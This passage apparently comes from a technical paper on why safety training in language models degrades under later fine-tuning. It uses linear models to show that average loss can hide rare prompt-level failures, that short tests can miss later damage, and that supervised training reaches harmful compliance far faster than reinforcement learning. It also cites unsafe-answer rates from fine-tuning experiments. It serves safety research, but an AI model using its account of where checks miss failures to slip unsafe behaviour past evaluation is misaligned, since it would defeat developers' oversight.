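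Results also vary by question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment on individual questions afterwards. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce clearly better-aligned models at the same or lower training loss. Linear regression with small steps predicts this, because the schedule affects the result there only through the sum of the learning rates.

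### Inferences that the linear results do not support

#### From average loss to rare failures

Average safety loss can rise only slightly even when the model fails completely on rare prompts. Suppose one safety prompt in 10,000 has a feature that no other prompt has. If fine-tuning changes the model's output on that prompt from 1 (refuse) to 0 (comply), the average loss rises by only $\tfrac12\times10^{-4} = 0.00005$. The average loss is so flat along that feature's direction that it wouldn't count among the sensitive directions of Springer, Lee and colleagues.

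Average loss does limit how common such failures can be. If the average squared change in output is 0.0001, the output can change by 1 or more on at most one prompt in 10,000. This bound is useful when prompts arrive at random, but not when someone searches for the ones that fail. A linear model also gives the change on any particular input, $x^\top(w_t-w_S)$. A developer who suspects a rare failure can therefore calculate it directly, but only after identifying which inputs to check.

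#### From short runs to long ones

The $t^4$ formula is an approximation for the start of training. In the two-weight example, it overestimates the safety loss later on, giving 0.018 at $\tau = 1$, where the true value is 0.005, and 11 at $\tau = 5$, where the true value is 0.096. It is more dangerous to assume that later damage will be small because early damage is, since a test at $\tau = 0.2$ would find almost no damage.

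The measurements by Guo and colleagues show both kinds of error. After 100 instructions, LoRA seemed to protect the Qwen model with 256 added safety examples, since only 0.1% of its answers were unsafe, but after 5,000 instructions 21.2% were. With full fine-tuning, five of the six models gave slightly fewer unsafe answers after 5,000 instructions than after 100, so the early rise didn't continue.

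The exact linear solution covers runs of any length and gives a reason not to trust a short test. It can't correct for features that change during fine-tuning, and first-order bounds on forgetting have the same limitation.

#### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

The regression formulas are written for fixed $H$ and $w_T$, which supervised fine-tuning provides because its data are fixed. They do not describe reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each, so the training data change along with the weights.

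The difference can be very large for a behaviour that starts out rare. Suppose a model with fixed features complies with a type of harmful request with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s = w^\top x$ and $x$ has length 1. Supervised training on an example of compliance raises $s$ at a rate of $1-p$. Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing raises $s$ at an average rate of $p(1-p)$, because the model must happen to comply before it gets any reward. Starting from $p = 0.0001$, supervised training reaches $p = 0.5$ after about 10 units of time, and reinforcement learning after about 10,000.

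This calculation also shows that the behaviour of a model whose score is linear in its weights can be worked out under reinforcement learning, but only from the equations for that kind of training. The calculation covers later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether safety training by reinforcement learning lasts longer. Guo and colleagues added safety through supervised examples and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They did not compare these methods with safety training by reinforcement learning, and note that it might withstand harmless fine-tuning better or worse.
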